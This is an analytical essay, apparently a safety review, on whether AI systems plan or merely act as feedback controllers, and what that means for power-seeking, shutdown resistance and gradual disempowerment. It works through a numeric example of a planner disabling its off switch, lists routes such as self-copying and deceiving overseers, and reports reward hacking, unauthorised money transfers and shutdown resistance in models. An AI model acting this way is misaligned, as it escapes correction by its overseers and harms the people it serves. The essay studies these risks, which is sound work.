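| Ordinary thermostat | Borderline | Fails | Maximum, if each choice is the only best one |
| Thermostat with the swapping rule | Borderline or agent | Passes for a reversed heater | High, except while it is wrong |
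| AlphaGo's frozen network without search | Agent | Generally fails | High, if it plays well |
| Robot that searches an updated map | Agent | Passes for a blocked corridor | High |

Only the robot is certain to be planning, and none of the tests distinguishes it from the other systems. The tests by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal accounts for behaviour, and a good controller can score as well as a good planner. Neither group was trying to separate the two. The test by Kenton and colleagues comes nearer to separating them, because a planner will usually choose differently once its world model reflects a change. But Kenton and colleagues say they require much less than Ngo's list of properties, which includes planning, and their test lets a system learn about the change through repeated trials.

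In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo examine a system's internal states and actions rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system can't see everything relevant. They check whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about the hidden facts should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This uses more information than behaviour alone, but a system that looked up the best action for each belief in a stored table would pass as easily as one that worked out each action by looking ahead.

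A stricter version of the reversed-heater test would tell the system about the change in advance and count only its first action. The thermostat with the swapping rule reacts only after the room gets colder, whereas a planner with an updated model should leave the heating off from the start. Experimenters disconnect the food in the devaluation test for the same reason. An engineer could still give the thermostat a second rule for announced reversals, so the evaluator would need changes that nobody had prepared the system for. The evaluator would also need a way to tell the system about the change, which is difficult with a thermostat but easy with a language model.

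## What the argument for power-seeking needs

Tests based on behaviour can give a good feedback controller the same score as a good planner, but the best-known argument for expecting dangerous AI applies differently to the two. According to this argument, power, in the form of money, computing resources, influence or freedom from interference, helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with a goal its designers didn't intend would have a reason to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up the way a power-seeking system would.

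Carlsmith's full argument has six premises. The first is that such systems will be feasible by 2070, and the last is that the result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Planning matters most in the middle of the argument, where a system with unintended goals starts to seek power.

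### Five premises

That step assumes five things about the system and its surroundings:

- The system has goals that reach beyond its present task.
- It has a model of the world that includes the people overseeing it.
- It picks actions by their predicted outcomes.
- Resources and continued operation would help with most of the goals it might have.
- It is capable enough to succeed.

A thermostat has no long-term goal, however long it runs, because it responds only to the present error. A planner may lack one too. A chess program's goal ends with the game, however many moves ahead it looks. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals would weaken the motive for seeking power, because a plan that produces results next year is useless to a system whose goals concern only today. However, people will want AI systems to run factories and experiments over long periods, and Carlsmith expects that training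 on tasks with many steps will tend to produce longer-term goals.

Neither a thermostat nor AlphaGo has a model of its overseers. A network that works by trained reactions may have the relevant information without using it to choose actions. Carlsmith points out that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation while training it on large amounts of internet text.

Unlike simple controllers, planners by definition choose actions based on their predicted outcomes. Trained reactions are harder to classify, because a system with many good ones might pass Carlsmith's test for planning in familiar situations but fail it in unfamiliar ones.

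Whether resources are useful depends on the goal and the world, not on how the system works. A bigger heater would have helped the room that got stuck at 17 degrees, but its controller had no way to use that fact. Training can teach a system to use resources even if the system can't work out for itself that they are useful. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away beforehand. It is unclear how much planning the players did. The experimenters also did nothing to discourage them from taking control of objects, and probably hoped they would.

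Capability doesn't require planning either, since a simple controller can run a power station. But Carlsmith has in mind abilities that could win a system more power than people gave it, and a controller of one quantity has none of these. They include hacking, persuasion and military strategy at a level above the best humans, and a broadly trained network might have several of them.

Planning therefore guarantees only one of the five premises.

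### Switching the machine off

A thermostat does nothing about a person's plan to switch it off, because it senses only the temperature.

A different controller might regulate its own power supply, going to a charger when its battery is low and switching to a spare battery when the mains fails. If someone pulls the plug in an emergency, this machine keeps running. It resists shutdown in a sense, but only in the ways its designer built in. It can't distinguish a power cut from a person's decision, and if the person removes the spare battery first, it has no other response. A network could learn similar reactions in training. If moving away from people near its switch earned it more reward, it might keep doing so without predicting what they would do.

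A planner can act to prevent a shutdown before anyone attempts one. Suppose finishing its job is worth 100 to it and an unfinished job is worth nothing. It predicts a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch would delay the job, reducing its value by 5. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and disabling it is worth 100 − 5 = 95. If the switch is out of reach, the planner can look for other methods, and it can find ones its designer didn't foresee. Carlsmith's list includes making backup copies, misleading people about its goals and making people more dependent on it.

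The same planner leaves the switch alone if we change one of the other premises:

- If the shutdown will come only after the job is done and the planner cares about nothing later, leaving the switch alone is worth 100 and disabling it 95.
- If its world model doesn't include the switch, it sees nothing to gain by disabling it.
- If an attempt to disable the switch would fail half the time and lead to immediate shutdown, the attempt is worth only 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45.
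- If it also values leaving people in charge, and gives this a weight of more than 25, it accepts the risk of shutdown.

A planner might also never consider disabling the switch. Carlsmith imagines an electricity-grid controller that plans to supply electricity to one town when its designers wanted it to supply two, but never considers plans for gaining power. Training might produce such a system by penalising any power-seeking that people notice. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy to get right, because the system would have to keep overlooking useful plans that it could find using its world model.

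### How many goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) analyzes mathematically how common such incentives are. Suppose a system can either switch off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If the values of all four outcomes are drawn at random in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so for three quarters of the goals drawn, the best choice is to stay on.

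The result doesn't depend on how we draw the values. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour one action over a second when, for any set of values, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. They prove that this holds in many environments where the options available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled.

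They measure a system's power in a given state as the average value it could achieve from there by acting perfectly, taken over many possible goals and leaving out the value of the state itself. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single outcome that follows "off" is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three that follow "on" is worth 0.75 on average. The system therefore has more power if it stays on.

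The system must also give weight to future outcomes. Suppose staying on leads first to an intermediate state with its own random value. A system that weighs only the next state compares being off with that intermediate state, so only half of all goals favour staying on.

The argument does not assume that the system plans. Turner and colleagues describe a policy by what it does, so a robot that follows painted arrows to the best outcome is as optimal as one that searches for the route. But optimality is an extreme requirement, because the system must never choose an action when a better one is available.

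Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed this requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which showed that the tendency extends to retargetable decision procedures, those that can be pointed at many different goals by changing a parameter. Suppose a careless chooser picks the best of the four outcomes 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It stays on with probability 0.9 for three quarters of goals and 0.3 for the rest, so despite its mistakes it is likely to stay on for most goals. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to survive at least one more step, because death leaves so few later states to reach.

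A procedure can be retargetable without planning. Suppose a robot stores, for every target, which way to move from each location. It changes its route when someone gives it a new target, but it only looks up each step. A thermostat is also retargetable, because anyone can turn its dial. But the dial only sets a temperature, and no setting lets the thermostat affect whether it is switched off. The result therefore implies nothing about whether a thermostat will resist shutdown.

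For a network trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function can serve as the adjustable parameter and training as part of the decision procedure. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. If a network was rewarded for reaching red doors but learned to seek red objects, it no longer optimises that reward once the doors are blue, so the prediction does not apply to it there.

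### From useful to sought

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe requires. Even if power would help with many goals, few systems might pursue it, and those that do might not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many personal goals. It doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

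Carlsmith considered a similar objection, that most people are not very power-hungry, and replied that people take effort and risk into account. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Effort and risk explain some of people's restraint, but not why someone would turn down a safe robbery. A forecast for the shutdown example therefore needs separate estimates of the effort and risk of disabling the switch and of the value of leaving people in charge.

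Thorstad uses the Dreamland example to challenge the counting itself. In the example, designers replace the single "off" state with ten harmless dream states in which the system counts sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the group. The small example then has thirteen outcomes, ten of them dreams, so 10/13 or about 77% of randomly drawn goals favour entering Dreamland. If real systems would follow the count, designers could remove the danger by adding dream states. If they would recognise that the dreams are all much alike, then counting outcomes doesn't predict what they do, and having a single "off" state is no longer a reason to expect them to resist shutdown.

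Another objection is that training does not choose a system's goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour staying switched on is not the probability that training will produce one of them. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of Thorstad's values would favour a crime. But Thorstad's preference is not luck, because upbringing and learning do not pick values at random.

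Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without trying to make them as secure as possible, just as someone can leave a door unlocked without posting a guard to keep it that way. Gallow concludes that showing agents will seek power in any worrying sense requires more specific assumptions about what they want.

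These objections show that the theorems are not forecasts. They weaken Carlsmith's informal version less, because it doesn't depend on counting outcomes. It relies on money, computing resources and skilled labour being useful in practice for many different goals, and it applies only to systems that already have goals their designers didn't intend.

So a great deal depends on the goals that training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, arguing that the clearest cases of misdirected goals involve very simple systems. One such system learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an already outdated OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, the model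 said no and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act during a real task. As Carlsmith notes, a system can understand what people want without having that as its goal.

### Do goals carry over from task to task?

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that trained systems will have goals in the everyday sense that they will work toward an end and get around obstacles. It doubts that training will give them one set of goals that stays the same in every situation and concerns the world after the task is over. It also doubts that they will choose their actions mainly to achieve such goals.

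Two well-known accounts of an AI takeover depend on this assumption. In Evan Hubinger's, a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves a later goal of its own. In Ajeya Cotra's, a model comes to value reward itself and seizes control to secure more of it.

The essay's alternative is a very capable assistant that gets its goals from its instructions. It might make sure that someone is on time for a meeting next Thursday, or investigate a scientific question. In both cases it plans for results that come after the conversation. It pursues some outcome in every task, but it doesn't follow that it pursues the same outcome in every task. According to the essay, an essay by Gillen and Barnett, which predicts that powerful AI systems will act roughly as optimisers of outcomes, shows at most that such systems pursue some outcome in each task. A standing private goal would also compete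 with the current task, so training should tend to remove it.

Some researchers respond that many long-term goals would lead a model to fake good behaviour, while only a few match what people want. The essay answers this counting argument with a parody by Quintin Pope, in which an image generator secretly draws a llama in its early layers, then erases it before drawing the requested picture. There are many possible llamas, but their number is irrelevant without some reason to expect a llama at all, and the same is true of long-term goals.

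Another response is that an assistant with a temporary goal might try to preserve it, since a system is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. The essay replies that this gives the assistant a reason to preserve the goal, but that other values might outweigh this reason. For example, a sprinter who badly wants a gold medal may still refuse to poison the other runners.

A reader's reply describes how a goal could last without being part of the trained network. A page of text happens to give one copy of an assistant a harmful goal. That copy hacks into some computers and starts more copies, giving each the same page and a report on progress so far, so the goal persists through the text. This is a thought experiment, but language-model agents already carry text from one step to the next.

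Gillen defends the opposing view in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue with a sceptic named Matt. They consider an AI system that can complete a six-month machine learning project. Matt thinks it could know how to hack into a server for more GPUs, the chips used to train AI, without ever considering it. He thinks a system can become more capable by memorising better judgements and habits that combine more effectively, without a general search over everything it knows. For example, it might look ahead when choosing chess moves but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

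Gillen replies that if such pieces combine into planning that copes with completely new obstacles, we should model the whole system as a planner, however messy its parts. Research repeatedly requires a system to notice that it lacks something, work out how to get it, and use it. A system that had learned this pattern in thousands of contexts would probably apply it when it ran short of GPUs. Gillen estimates that any truly original six-month project has more than ten parts that are less like the training data than getting more GPUs is. Matt has no refutation, but isn't sure that people's sense of what is "different" matches how trained systems generalise.

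Gillen's argument supports the claim that such a system could think of taking the GPUs. It gives weaker support to the claim that the system would take them, since the system could think of doing so and decide against it. Gillen accepts that a planner with a rule against gaining control of more GPUs could exist and be stable, but thinks that training in such a rule would be about as hard as training in the right goal.

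The two positions conflict less than they seem. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* is about goals that carry over from one task to the next, while Gillen's system would take the GPUs to finish its present task. In a six-month task, extra resources and continued operation help with the task itself. So even if the essay is right about training, its conclusion becomes less reassuring as people give AI systems longer tasks.

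### Learned search and learned control

Demski, whose distinction between selection and control separated chess programs from thermostats, applied a similar distinction to trained networks in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A network with learned search contains a planning procedure. Learned control is broader, covering any strategy that steers effectively toward an outcome, including thermostat-like rules and memorised moves. Demski lists the possibilities in order:

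- trying every strategy
- searching with shortcuts
- closing in on an answer in steps, as when someone repeatedly halves the range it could lie in
- calculating the answer directly
- working through a short series of questions
- looking it up in a table

Demski sees no need to distinguish controllers from searchers, arguing that they are equally worrying if they are equally effective at causing harm.

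Demski argues that real networks compress what works into general patterns instead of storing separate moves, and that these patterns may generalise wrongly to new situations. Demski is replying to the objection that training wouldn't lead a network to memorise good strategies for a goal it never trained on. If gathering resources is part of many successful strategies, a network could learn to gather them without predicting why they help.

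Carlsmith sketches an argument for expecting power-seeking that doesn't mention agency. Suppose a system brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated situations, and we expect it to do the same in a new situation where gaining power would help. We should then expect it to seek power there. The argument depends on whether the behaviour will carry over to the new situation. Carlsmith adds that the argument is weaker if training rewarded the outcome but penalised visible power-seeking.

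Demski also gives a reason to treat planners differently. A network that has learned one harmful habit won't necessarily have others that serve the same end. For example, it might hoard computing time but do nothing to hide it. If the network represents a goal separately and plans how to achieve it, it can find that hiding the hoard also helps, and its harmful behaviors start to support one another. Demski doesn't think this justifies ignoring controllers, but accepts that an explicit goal may be easier to build a theory around.

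"Equally effective" is a demanding condition. The cold store's three stored rules worked as well as the planner only until someone installed a stronger machine. A harmful habit can do a lot of damage in conditions like those of training, but changing those conditions is more likely to stop a habit than to stop a planner that adapts.

### Planners that do not act

A satnav uses a map to compare routes by journey time and displays the fastest, but the driver turns the wheel. A robot taxi running the same program plans in the same way, but also acts on the plan. The guided missile in *Selection vs Control* is the reverse of the satnav, since it probably acts without comparing plans.

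Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to keep prediction separate from action in much more capable systems. They cite growing evidence of deception, self-preservation and resistance to shutdown in trained models. They attribute these behaviors to training models to imitate people, who have such drives, and to rewarding answers for their effect on the people judging them.

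The proposed predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguishes "someone claimed that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so that it treats what people say as evidence to explain rather than an example to follow. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it. The predictor can forecast what a schemer would do, or what effects its own answer would have, but it isn't supposed to choose answers for those effects.

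Ordinary code around the predictor decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how likely a particular harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, then compares the logarithms of the odds. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it. The difference is

log(0.01/0.99) − log(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3

With a limit of 2, the code would withhold the answer.

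This check fails if the predictor understates the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, and that such patterns of error are rare among possible predictors and not directly rewarded by training. They prove that, under assumptions about both points, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite the check. The proof shows how the design could be safe, but it depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare. The paper also sets out what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method for it.

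Answering questions may involve planning. Carlsmith points out that a good forecaster might have to plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Bengio and colleagues want to put any such agency in code that people can inspect. Even without a robot arm or an internet connection, a system that chose its answers for their effects could act through the people who read them. Their training rule also addresses this problem.

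A program that accurately reports its predictions can still become part of a planner. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's work. One program predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another writes plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. No single program has to pursue earnings, but together they make plans and carry them out.

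Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside such a system. The guarantees also don't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Someone could ask an honest predictor which of a thousand plans would most probably give them control of a company, then carry out that plan. The goal would come from the person, the search from the list of plans, and the world model from the predictor.

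## Harm from feedback loops that do not plan

A feedback controller that can apply enough force can kill people without predicting anything, as happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It can be dangerous even though, unlike a planner, it can't scheme to stay switched on.

### One sensor and a moving tail

A wing loses lift if its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too large. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack.

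The controlled variable in this loop was the angle of attack, and the sensor was a vane that measured it. The set point was a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. MCAS acted only when the reading was above this threshold, much as a thermostat heats only when a room is too cold. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

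The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before and that the new one was off by 21 degrees. At one point in the flight, it read 18 degrees while the right sensor read −3.

Pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control wheel. But using the switch also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again if the reading was still high five seconds later. The designers assumed that pilots would use the switch to rebalance the aircraft completely. The flight recorder logged 13 activations in just over three minutes, and the pilots countered every one. The aircraft later dived into the sea.

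The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified another flaw. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever its position, so the commands added up. One early command on the Lion Air flight moved it by 2.3 units on a 17-unit scale. If pilots undid 2 units after every such command, the stabiliser would still shift by 3 units after ten commands. The heated room's accumulated error could grow in the same way, but the heater's maximum limited the damage.

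On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

The second crash was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, which killed all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right one read about 15. MCAS issued four nose-down commands. The third had no effect because the crew had cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but they couldn't move the stabiliser far enough by hand at that speed. After they went back to the electric switches, the fourth command moved it from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft dived.

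The NTSB, the US accident investigator, disputes the Ethiopian explanation of the sensor's failure and thinks a bird most likely knocked off the vane. MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way whatever the cause. The two crashes killed 346 people (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

Boeing then changed the loop so that MCAS checks both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column. These changes limited the harm that one wrong reading could do without giving MCAS a world model or a different goal.

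### A selling program that ignored the price

A loop can also do damage when its sensor works perfectly. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The regulators did not name the investor, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), many reports identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

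The program measured how many contracts had traded in the previous minute and sold to keep its own share of trading at a set point of 9%, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had once spent more than five hours on a sale of this size using a method based on price and time as well as volume.

Selling in proportion to volume normally makes sense, because heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding many lasting buyers. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

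A simplified calculation shows how the program's own sales could feed back into its sensor. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells x. If nobody resells its contracts, the program settles where

x = 0.09(10,000 + x)

which is about 989 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five more times within the minute, the equation becomes

x = 0.09(10,000 + 6x)

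and the program settles at about 1,957. If each contract changes hands more than about ten more times, the program never settles and sells more every minute.

E-Mini prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The selling program could have contributed to this without malfunctioning. Price was not part of its feedback loop, so it could have held its share of trading at exactly 9% throughout.

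It was not the only cause. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, regulators initially thought the fall in E-Minis might have resulted from the turmoil rather than triggered it. They also noted that many traders had withdrawn from the market. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud the following year. Some of the high-frequency programs probably also forecast prices. The crash therefore shows that a simple controller can make a market panic worse, but it does not show that the panic involved no planning.

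### Language models that see their own results

A language model becomes part of a loop when it receives the results of its earlier outputs as new input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies how such loops can raise a score while causing unintended harm.

One example is a model that rewrites its earlier Twitter posts to attract more engagement, such as replies and shares. The sensor measures engagement, which is also the controlled variable, and the action is to write a new version. The loop has no set point in the strict sense, because each version is meant to get more engagement than the last. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

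This process needs little foresight. The bacterium moved toward food by comparing the present with the recent past, and a model can move toward more provocative posts in a similar way. The model could also predict how readers would react to several drafts and choose between them, but the rise in toxicity alone doesn't show that it did.

Alexander Pan and colleagues also describe loops in which a model changes its approach after meeting an obstacle. For example, an agent that gets an insufficient-funds error while paying a bill might move money from another account without permission. This looks more like planning, since the agent finds a means to an end, but moving money may just be a common response to that error in the model's training data.

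In either case, a test that examines one answer at a time can miss the problem. If each round made a post 5% more hostile, a test of the first round would find a small effect, but ten rounds would make the post 63% more hostile.

Later work found related effects in other tasks. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays using ratings from a second copy of the same model. The ratings diverged from people's judgements, so an essay's score could rise without the essay improving. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that several OpenAI models learned to cheat on tasks without further training, by reflecting on their previous attempts and rewards. This reflection may involve planning, so the result is weaker evidence about loops that do not plan. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026,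 and a more capable model might notice the side effects sooner or find more effective ways to raise its score.

### Loops made of institutions

Some loops run through many companies and governments. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes them in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out its steps. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will keep going if one wanders off, and different people can lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than particular agents do.

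In Critch's main example, companies adopt software that automates management. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so more companies automate. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, faster than governments can follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate as well, but all three end the same way.

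Critch suggests that competitive pressure is the control loop behind these stories. Sales and profits act as the sensor, and production is roughly the controlled variable. The actions are investment, which expands the faster producers, and bankruptcy, which removes the slower ones. The set point keeps moving because each company has to keep up with its rivals. Critch advises against calling the process an agent, even though it contains a loop.

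*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a different kind of failure, in which feedback loops that protect people weaken. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human workers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that relies on taxes from wages also has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If AI systems do most of the work and supply most of the tax revenue, these pressures weaken.

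By the formula for the heated room, a loop with a gain of 4 lets through one fifth of a disturbance, but if the gain falls to 0.25, it lets through four fifths. As a rough analogy, a policy that harms citizens might meet less resistance once the government no longer needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

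Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they argue this would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the paper's milder scenario, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, while in the worst one they can no longer afford food or energy.

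This argument is a forecast, and oil states are only a partial precedent because people still run their governments and armies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress through late 2026 makes that assumption easier to accept, but the argument also requires companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI, and they could refuse.

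### Is someone inside the loop planning?

Critics of these accounts object that the harm comes from planners inside the loop. Companies plan their investments, and AI systems able to run companies would presumably plan too. If a company were heading toward disaster, an automated chief executive that served its shareholders' interests would warn them and help them negotiate a way out with other companies. If it didn't, the problem would be the familiar one of an AI system with the wrong goals.

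A defender can reply that the planners' goals might be nearly right. Suppose a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check the executive's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels most of them to keep up with competitors. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but none wants to do so alone. The chief executive is following instructions, and nobody intends the resulting loss of oversight.

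Small errors could also build up. If each of 10,000 decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, only about 37% would remain. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, so it matters that the board has cancelled its meetings.

The disagreement depends partly on how much human oversight slows companies' growth. If a group of companies without oversight grows by 10% a year and an equally large group with oversight grows by 9.9%, the group without oversight will take about 760 years to become twice as large as the other. If the group with oversight grows by only 5%, the group without it will be ten times as large after 50 years. Critics of Critch's stories expect the slowdown to be closer to the first case, at least in the long run, while Critch is more worried about an early period in which companies that ignore human values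 could quickly get ahead.

The objection is right that these loops contain planners, and a world of thermostats would not produce such loops. But the argument requires only that the planners plan to make a profit, not that they plan to disempower humanity. An evaluator could examine every AI system in such an economy for a plan to take over and find none.

### Accidental and planned harm

These harms did not require a machine to deceive anyone. The Lion Air pilots lacked information about MCAS because it was missing from the flight manual and their training. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining control of it, and that this can happen with systems far below superintelligence.

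The damage a loop can do depends on its speed, reach and authority. The market the selling program traded in fell too fast for most people to respond. MCAS flew on every 737 MAX, so a single design flaw put the whole fleet at risk. MCAS also had the authority to overpower the pilots' control columns. An engineer can measure these properties without knowing whether the system plans.

A simple controller is usually easier to stop than a planner. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its crash encountered the same fault, switched off the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. MCAS had no other way to push the nose down. A planner that needed the motor and understood what the switch did might have acted to stop the crew from using it. A repair to a simple controller also tends to last, because the controller doesn't search for ways around it.

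But a switch helps only if someone recognises the problem in time to use it. The earlier crew reported some faults but didn't mention cutting the power, and the next crew didn't identify the runaway stabiliser. The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault after the first crash, but grounded the fleet only after the second.

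A feedback loop spread across institutions may have no off switch. A company that stops automating can lose its customers to competitors, and companies can respond to a law protecting managers' jobs by automating engineering first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

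Blocking one route to disempowerment leaves others open, because many people and companies are looking for ways to compete, even if none of them is trying to disempower humanity. In this respect, the competitive feedback loop resembles a planner more than MCAS. Critch therefore proposes changing the rules of competition as well as the individual AI systems, for example through agreements that let companies slow down together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure and protect human influence, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

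## Evidence from language-model agents

A language model in a loop can end up writing more hostile posts or moving money without permission, whether or not it plans. Some language-model agents have deceived people and attacked real organisations during tests, so it matters which kind of agency they have and whether it explains what they did.

### A predictor inside a loop

Suppose a language-model agent runs the heating in a house. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing instructions ("keep the room at 20 degrees until Friday"), a list of available commands and the latest temperature. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as "heating on". The program finds the command, carries it out, adds the new temperature to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit.

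*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this design as a split between a learned predictor and an engineered controller. The controller determines which commands exist, what the model can remember, how often it can retry and when it must stop. The model can affect the world only by writing text that the controller can interpret. An animal has no such boundary, because signals about its hunger, alertness and errors of movement constantly reach the circuits that choose its actions without first being put into words.

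The loop gives the heating agent feedback-controller agency, at least if the model follows its instructions. The set point is a phrase in those instructions, the measurement comes back as text, and the model compares the two. The agent might also plan, and this could happen in several places. The program could ask the model for five plans, have it rate them, and carry out the highest-rated one. The model could write out the alternatives and their likely results in its reasoning. Or the network could compare alternatives internally before it writes anything, as the Sokoban network compared routes. Whether a model plans or only reacts may therefore depend on the program that uses it.

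It is hard to say how much agency a language model has by itself, because what an agent can do also depends on the program around the model, called the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks. They report that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model can finish longer tasks with a better harness. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that behaviour can change when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and that small repairs to the harness can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. An evaluator who finds no planning in an agent has tested only one model in one harness, and the finding may no longer hold after a software update.

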